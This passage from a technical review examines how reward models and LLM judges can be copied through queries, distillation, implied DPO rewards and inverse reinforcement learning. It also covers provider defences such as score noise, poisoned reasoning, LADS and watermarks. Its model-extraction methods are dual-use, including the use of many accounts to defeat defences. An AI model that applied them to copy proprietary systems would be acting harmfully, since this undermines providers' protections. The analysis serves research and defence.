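Training averages out noise just as it averages out rounding errors, so a copier never has to rely on one noisy score. For example, the reward model described earlier has an output layer with 4,097 unknowns on top of a public language model. If the copier knows the public model and fits the output layer to $n$ noisy scores, the surrogate's typical error is about $\sqrt{4097/n}$ when $n$ is large. The table shows how often each person would put the two responses in the wrong order, assuming the surrogate's errors on the two are independent.

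| Who compares the responses | Scores bought | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who asks once about each | 2 | 36% |
| Customer who asks 16 times about each and averages | 32 | 8% |
| Copier with a small training set | 41,000 | about 14% |
| Copier with a large training set | 410,000 | about 0.02% |

After 41,000 queries, the copier has a surrogate that is more accurate than a single answer from the service, and can use it on any number of new responses for free. A real surrogate of a fully fine-tuned reward model would have other errors, so these figures overstate the copier's accuracy. But in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, surrogates of a real reward model also improved despite noisy preferences.

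Noise also makes a reward model less useful for its most common purpose, picking the best of several drafts. If the true scores of 16 drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best draft is on average 1.77 above the mean. If the provider adds noise with the same standard deviation, the draft that scores highest is on average only 1.25 above the mean. The customer would do about as well with six drafts and exact scores. A developer who runs reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of scores suffers less, because the errors partly cancel over the run. Noise therefore harms customers roughly in inverse proportion to how much they buy, which is the opposite of what the provider wants.

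Tang and colleagues point out that anyone can remove fresh noise by sending the same query repeatedly and averaging the answers. A provider can prevent this by computing the noise from the text of the query, so that the same response always gets the same error. The customer in the second row of the table would then stay at 36%. This would have little effect on the copier, because the errors on different responses still cancel in training.

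To keep training from averaging out the errors it adds to its scores, the provider would have to give similar responses similar errors, for example by always scoring legal advice too high. The surrogate would then learn the error. But honest customers get the same error, and a language model trained on the scores will exploit it. The provider is in effect selling a worse reward model. This may be sensible if it keeps the better model for its own use, but selling access to an older version would be simpler.

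### Text that teaches badly

A provider can alter text more freely than a score, because there are many ways to explain the same correct answer and a reader may not care which one they get. Several methods use this freedom to produce reasoning that is hard for another model to learn from. Their developers tested them mainly on mathematics and general knowledge, with the provider's model as teacher and the copy as student.

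Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know what student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It first works out $g$, the direction in which changing the stand-in's weights $\theta$ would most increase its errors on a set of test problems. It then makes two copies of the stand-in, one shifted slightly in that direction and one in the opposite direction. For each possible next token $v$, it computes

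$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v;\,\theta+\epsilon g) - \log p(v;\,\theta-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the shifted copy gives to the token and $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the better copy does, then training on that token should push a student's weights in the harmful direction. The teacher samples its next token with probability proportional to

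$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ controls how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poisoning.

In one test on school mathematics, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, while the student's fell from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the teacher's accuracy fell by 4% and the student's fell from 52% to 40%. The stand-in and the student came from different model families, so the provider didn't need to guess the student's design. Running the stand-in alongside the teacher roughly doubled the computation, though a smaller stand-in would add less.

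However, the damage from poisoning may not last. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students on poisoned reasoning and then gave them reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as a serious competitor probably would. Students that had received low or moderate poisoning caught up almost completely with the unpoisoned one. They also outperformed a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the poisoned text still helped them. Only the strongest poisoning had a lasting effect, and it cut the teacher's performance by 86%. Even the low setting reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, which Javaheri and colleagues think is too much for a commercial service. All the models were small, with the student at half a billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

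Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher, which avoids the extra computation. They retrain only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, to make a loss of roughly this form small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} - \lambda\, m_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{stand-in}}\big)$$

The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second encourages it to choose words that a small stand-in model wouldn't predict. The switch $m_t$ is 1 while the teacher is reasoning and 0 when it gives its final answer, so the second term affects only the reasoning.

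The defence changed a 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy by between −2.4 and +1.5 percentage points across four tests. A small Llama student lost 9 to 21 points and a small Gemma student 20 to 39. These losses are hard to judge because the paper defines the comparison student in one place as a student trained on the undefended teacher and in another as the student before any training. The strength of the defence, $\lambda$, also needs careful tuning. When Li and colleagues raised it to a little over three times its normal value, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to near zero.

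Accuracy scores don't measure how much a defence harms the reasoning that users read. In a typical successful case, the defended teacher added expressions of doubt and needless checks. In a failed case, which Li and colleagues call rare, it mixed languages and wrote nonsense before giving the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the rest stays coherent and the changes are harder to detect.

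These methods need a lot of text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that replacing 30 tokens in the reasoning had little effect on student models, probably because 30 was too few. Rewriting the reasoning more thoroughly cut a student model's accuracy on a hard knowledge test to about 10%, close to guessing. A judge that returns only "7" leaves one token to alter, which is probably why DOGe had so little effect in Sun and colleagues' tests.

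If a judge returns explanations with its verdicts, the provider has more text to alter, but a copier can delete the explanations and train on the verdicts, just as the copier of a classifier can ignore the probabilities. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, explanations raised a small surrogate's agreement with GPT-5.4 by about 11 points, so even perfectly poisoned explanations might lower an alert copier's agreement by no more than that. The provider could achieve the same reduction by not returning explanations, and customers wouldn't have to read bad ones.

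### Giving different accounts the same luck

Some defences start distorting answers only after a customer's queries look suspicious, which spares most honest customers but fails if the copier uses many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents LADS, a defence designed for that case. LADS controls the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words, without distorting any answer.

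The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers. An account's third query about adding fractions, for example, gets the random numbers reserved for third queries in that group. A customer with one account never gets the same random numbers twice, so the answers look just as they would without the defence. A copier with 50 accounts gets the same random numbers 50 times, so with those numbers similar questions produce similar answers.

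A student learns much less from near-duplicate answers than from varied ones. With $K$ accounts sending $T$ queries each, the usual bound on the gap between a student's training error and its error on new material shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. In the extreme case where the accounts receive identical answers, the bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A million answers spread over 50 accounts would then be no more useful than 20,000. In practice the copier's queries fall into many groups, and the defence weakens as they cover more groups.

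Diao and colleagues tested this with ten versions of each question. For the results in the table, LADS gave similar questions the same random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in sorting the questions.

| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
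| Competition mathematics, Llama 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still got 56% to 81% of the gains they would have got from ordinary answers. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that a copier who worked out how the provider groups queries could adapt to it. Honest customers lose nothing unless they use several accounts for similar questions, as a large research project might. The provider could exempt such customers.

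A conventional reward model uses no random numbers when it scores a response, so LADS has nothing to control. LADS could apply to an LLM judge, but it would have little effect if the judge would score a response 8 in 95 runs out of 100. It might be more useful for an interface that picks winners at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A copier can normally measure the margin between two responses by asking about the same pair many times, but under LADS, 50 accounts asking once each would all get the same answer. The copier could still learn from comparisons of different pairs.

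### Marking text to prove copying

A watermark gives the owner evidence after copying has happened, which could support a legal claim or a decision to cut off a customer, but it doesn't make copying harder. A common kind for text is the green-list watermark. Before each token, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, because the division changes with every token.

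Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In a text of $T$ tokens written without the watermark, about half should be green. If $G$ of them are, the test computes

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

With 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.2. For ordinary text, $z$ exceeds 4 about once in 30,000 tries, so 4 is a reasonable threshold.

To test for copying, the owner collects text from the suspected surrogate and counts the green tokens. Diao and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the watermark leaves detectable traces in a student even when only a small share of its training text was marked. They also describe fingerprinting methods, which choose the provider's words so that a student will pick up the pattern. But rewording the text before training may remove the pattern, a weakness that Javaheri and colleagues consider common to all defences based on subtle patterns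 in text.

A judge that writes 200 tokens of explanation with each verdict can include such a mark in every explanation. The mark is lost if the copier trains only on the verdicts.

### How much a score could carry

The provider can also hide a mark in the scores. For example, if scores have two decimals, a secret rule could determine whether the last digit is odd or even. This changes each score by at most 0.01, which is too little to matter to customers. If the owner later found a file of 100 scores that all followed the rule, the odds against coincidence would be about $10^{30}$ to 1. This would prove where the file came from and could help to catch a customer who resold the scores. The mark would not help to identify a surrogate, because the surrogate's own errors are far larger than 0.01 and would wipe out the pattern.

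A mark that survives training has to be larger, and the surrogate has to be able to learn it. Suppose the provider raises or lowers each score by $b$ according to a secret feature of the response, and the surrogate picks up a fraction $\rho$ of that difference. If the surrogate's other errors have standard deviation $e$ and the owner tests it on $n$ responses, the test statistic is about

$$z \approx \frac{\rho\, b \sqrt{n}}{e}$$

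With $b = 0.05$ and $e = 0.5$, a surrogate that learned the mark perfectly would reach a $z$ of 4 after 1,600 test responses. A surrogate that learned a tenth of the mark would need 160,000.

If the secret feature is effectively random, such as a code computed from the exact text, the surrogate can't learn it for new responses, so $\rho$ is close to zero. If the feature is something a model can recognise, such as a rare phrase, the surrogate can learn it, but so can a customer's language model. If the phrase adds 0.05 to the reward every time, the customer's model will tend to use it more often as reinforcement learning proceeds.

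Preferences and rankings leave even less room for marking. A provider could use a secret rule to pick the winner in nearly tied pairs, since customers hardly care which answer wins. If 5% of pairs are that close, 1,000 preferences contain about 50 marked answers, whereas a single 200-token explanation contains 200 marked choices. The rule would also have to be learnable, which raises the same problem with reinforcement learning.

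The owner may do better to leave the answers unaltered, so that honest customers lose nothing, and look for the target's existing quirks in the suspected copy. When 21 LLM judges compared the same responses, two judges agreed on only about half of the most disputed pairs. An owner could keep 200 such pairs secret and send them to the suspected copy. An independent judge should agree with the target on about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the suspected copy agreed on 160, that would be more than eight standard deviations above the expected number.

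This test could also produce both false positives and false negatives. Two reward models trained on the same public data may share quirks without either copying the other, so the owner would need to test several models known to be independent. Surrogates of image classifiers often failed to reproduce their targets' mistakes, so the test might miss a real copy.

To use either this test or a watermark in the scores, the owner must be able to query the suspected surrogate. A company that sells access to its surrogate can't easily prevent this. If a company keeps its surrogate private, the owner would probably need an audit clause in the contract or a court order to test it.

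## Learning the judgements without querying the reward model

A copier who can't query a reward model may still be able to use a language model trained on it. That training favours high-scoring responses, so a company that closes its scoring interface can still reveal something about the scores through its chatbot's behaviour. The copier may not need access to either model, because free reward models and other companies' judge models often produce the same judgements.

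### The reward implied by a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to work backwards from a trained language model to its reward. They start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the average reward without moving too far from a reference model. The reference is normally the same language model just before this stage of training. Training looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

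$$E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

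$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the copier compares two responses to the same prompt.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Training has made response A about 148 times as likely as before, a log ratio of 5, and response B about a twentieth as likely, a log ratio of −3. The log ratios differ by 8, so the margin is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The copier can then use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate that A beats B 69% of the time, without sending either response to the reward model.

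Rafailov and colleagues used the relation in the opposite direction. Their method, DPO, trains a language model directly on preferences by treating the log ratio as the reward, so it needs no separate reward model.

### What the copier would need

The calculation requires the probability that each model gives to a response the copier chooses. Anyone can compute these probabilities if the weights of both models are public, but commercial interfaces typically don't provide the probabilities. They also have to be precise, because a log ratio of 8 over a 400-token response is an average change of only about 2% in each token's probability.

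The copier also needs the right reference model. If they use another model $\pi'$, the log ratio gains an extra term, $\ln(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi')$, which varies between responses and so doesn't cancel. If a company publishes its raw base model and its finished chatbot but not the intermediate model, the ratio mixes the reward with what the chatbot learned from example answers.

Finally, the formula describes training that has reached its optimum. Real training often stops earlier, partly to avoid over-optimisation. It may also combine a reward model with other signals, such as whether a program passes its tests, in which case the implied reward reflects the mixture. Not knowing $\beta$ is a smaller problem, because $\beta$ affects only the scale of the margins and not the order of the responses.

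### How well implied rewards judge

Most tests of implied rewards use language models trained by DPO on known preferences. These tests measure how well such a reward works as a judge, but not how faithfully it would reproduce a hidden reward model.

Early results for implied rewards looked good. When Ai2's *RewardBench* launched, three of its top five reward models were openly released chat models trained with DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) then compared implied rewards with conventional reward models trained on the same preferences, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The two were about equally accurate on test data like the training data. On other data, the conventional model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, though by only 3% on average and 7% at most.

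Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness to a reliance on exact wording. A conventional reward model scores a response from the language model's internal summary of it, so two responses with the same meaning tend to get similar scores. An implied reward adds up the probabilities of particular tokens, so training can raise it for one response and leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for a paraphrase. In their experiments, implied rewards did worse than conventional reward models when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

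Newer open reward models are much more accurate than implied rewards. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implied reward of Ai2's Tulu-3-8B-DPO was higher for the preferred response in 55.4% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a free conventional reward model of the same size, scored 70.0%. Someone who only wants a grader would be better off downloading the Skywork model than calculating log ratios.

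### Inferring a reward from answers alone

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that would explain observed behaviour. It can use sampled answers instead of probabilities, which makes it more relevant to closed models.

*IR³* (2026) presents a version meant to detect reward hacking, where a language model exploits flaws in its reward. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the trained model with several from the model before training, and trains a new network to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives each response a score $R$ and picks response $i$ with probability

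$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

If the relation above holds, the best possible $R$ equals the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method still needs answers from the reference model. The network could also learn formatting instead of judgements, because if formatting is enough to identify the trained model's answers, training does little to make the network learn subtler differences.

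The clearest measurements come from *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a tool for auditing language models, so they trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text and then tried to recover the reward. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

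These figures measure how accurately the recovered rewards classify sentences, not how closely they match the original reward. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original, so they must have disagreed with it on some sentences. In a simpler experiment with one-adjective completions, Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the order of the scores. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.40, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Eight versions saved during a single training run all classified well but gave the same sentences quite different scores, so repeated runs of the method wouldn't all produce the same scores.

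The recovered reward nevertheless worked for training. On one test, 5.6% of the smaller model's outputs were toxic before reinforcement learning. Training on the original reward lowered this to 4.2%, and training on the recovered reward to 4.1%. For the larger model, the two rewards also gave nearly equal results.

However, this is weak evidence about commercial reward models. Toxicity is an unusually simple target, and the training examples were sentences already labelled toxic or non-toxic, which Joselowitz and colleagues call perfect demonstrations. Someone trying to copy a reward model from a chatbot's ordinary answers would have no such labels and would be trying to infer a reward that covers everything from tone to mathematics.

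### What ordinary answers teach

A copier can also train a student model on the chatbot's answers, without querying the reward model. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) did this in *"Yes, My LoRD."*, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. Their method, LoRD, uses the teacher's answers in place of a reward model. The student writes two responses and learns to prefer the one that training on the teacher's answer makes more likely.

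Fewer than 100 queries were enough for large gains on narrow tasks. With 64 queries, LoRD raised the student's accuracy on everyday physical reasoning from 62.2% to 78.5%, compared with the teacher's 82.8%. Simply imitating the teacher's answers raised it to 76.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on LoRD. On a test of common misconceptions, where the teacher scored only 41.4%, the student gained less than two points.

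Some of the teacher's safety training also transferred to the student, whose average toxicity rating on one set of sensitive prompts fell from 7.9 to 3.6. The student had learned to write the kind of response that the teacher's training favoured, which is what many people who copy a reward model ultimately want. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the student could also judge other models' responses.

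Results for a newer distilled model suggest that a copier can't count on getting a good judge from another model's answers alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. In tests by Su and colleagues, it averaged 63.1% across 16 sets of judging tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, averaged 66.3%. Models of that size trained specifically as judges scored between 67.4% and 74.1%. The first two models differ in more than distillation, so the gap between them doesn't show that distillation harms judgement.

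A model can also learn to judge answers that it can't write. Razin and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implied reward was right 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the model couldn't write a single correct route.

### What is free to download

Many good reward models have public weights. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten from the RewardBench leaderboard, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. If some of a target's quirks, such as its value biases, come from its base model, a surrogate built on the same base may share them before the copier sends the target any queries.

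Public preference data are also plentiful, and cover chat, summarisation, safety, mathematics and code. *RightDiff* (2026) combines about 109,000 pairs from public datasets with written evaluations by an open Qwen model, and needed no answers from a closed model at this stage. Its judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had higher average scores across two standard benchmarks than the proprietary LLM judges tested.

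Open models don't trail overall on RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues ranked an open Skywork model above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was better at mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%), but Skywork was better at spotting factual errors (84.6% to 75.5%) and recognising off-topic answers (98.4% to 80.5%). *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found a similar pattern for long responses. Conventional reward models did best overall, but most scored only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, where generative judges did better.

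Closed models have improved since then. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports accuracies of 91% to 93% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 95.0% on pairs from the same benchmark. The two tests used different selections of pairs, so the results don't prove that Skywork is better, but they give no sign that closed models are ahead.

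### A private reward model that was better

Benchmarks may not reflect what a private reward model has learned. Arena, a company that collects people's votes between chatbot responses, has trained a private reward model on more than five million human preferences. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on pairs where a person had picked a winner.

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Arena's private model | Public Skywork model |
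|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, the figures are about 75% and 62%. The difference also affected how other models were ranked. When Li and colleagues used each reward model to rank 18 leading chatbots on everyday questions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25.

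The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the data. Arena's model has 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the Skywork model, and a copier could train a model of that size on public preferences. Arena's model also learned from the same sort of votes that the test used, which gave it an advantage at predicting them. But that advantage is what the owner sells, because a customer who wants to know what Arena's voters will prefer can't find out from a model trained on other people's preferences.

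Arena has released some of its data, including a set of about 140,000 preferences, which is under 3% of five million. A surrogate trained on that set would be a better baseline than Skywork for measuring how much the private model adds, but Li and colleagues didn't train one.

### How often independent judges agree

A copier can also use a competitor's judge in place of a closed one. Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that one judge's errors don't help predict another's.

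To see what this means for copying, take two judges that are each right 92% of the time. The chance that both are wrong on a pair is

$$0.08^2 + 0.56 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 4.8\%$$

The two judges therefore agree on about 93.5% of pairs, whereas judges with independent errors would agree on 85%. When one is wrong, the other makes the same mistake about 60% of the time, so a stand-in judge can reveal many of the target's errors without any queries to the target.

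Agreement is lower on harder material. On pairs from a safety dataset, the same three judges were right only 71% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.60. By the same calculation, two of them would agree on about 84% of pairs. Both agreement estimates for these judges are well above the 74% average for the 21 judges described earlier. The zero-query baseline for a leading judge should therefore come from other leading judges, because a baseline from weak ones would make a copy look more impressive than it is.

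Small open language models are much poorer substitutes. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading judges, and the five that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 66% of the time on average. These were general models with up to 9 billion parameters, not specialised reward models like Skywork's, so this result is weak evidence about the best free alternatives.

Researchers don't know why leading judges share so many errors. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for the open models barely changed the correlation between the judges' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, and suggests several possible causes, including similar training data and overly literal readings of the rubric. The human labels may also be wrong in some cases.

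It is also unclear whether a copier should look for a substitute from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini judges had an error correlation of 0.40 with one another, about the same as the 0.42 between leading judges from different companies.

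### What is worth restricting

An owner can estimate how much restrictions would protect by collecting new verdicts from the people whose judgement the reward model is meant to reflect. If the private model predicts 75% of those verdicts and the best model a copier could build from public sources predicts 62%, the owner has a 13-point advantage to protect. If both predict 75%, hiding scores or capping queries inconveniences customers and protects very little, because a copier can build an equally accurate model without querying the private one.

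General helpfulness is probably in the second group, while private expert preferences are more likely to be in the first. Suppose a medical company pays doctors to compare 50,000 answers about drug interactions. Public datasets may contain few similar comparisons, and general judges may share the same misunderstandings. If they do, agreement among strong judges wouldn't be evidence that they could replace the doctors. The company should still test a few of these judges on comparisons it has kept back, because a leading model may already make the same judgements as the doctors.

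If the private preferences do add something, the company also has to protect the language models it trains on them. Selling answers through a chatbot reveals some of what the doctors prefer, but those answers are an inefficient way to learn how the doctors would rank two unfamiliar responses. Publishing the weights of both the chatbot and the model from just before reward training reveals much more, because anyone can then calculate the log ratios. A company that wants to release the finished model can keep the earlier one private, and most users would lose little.
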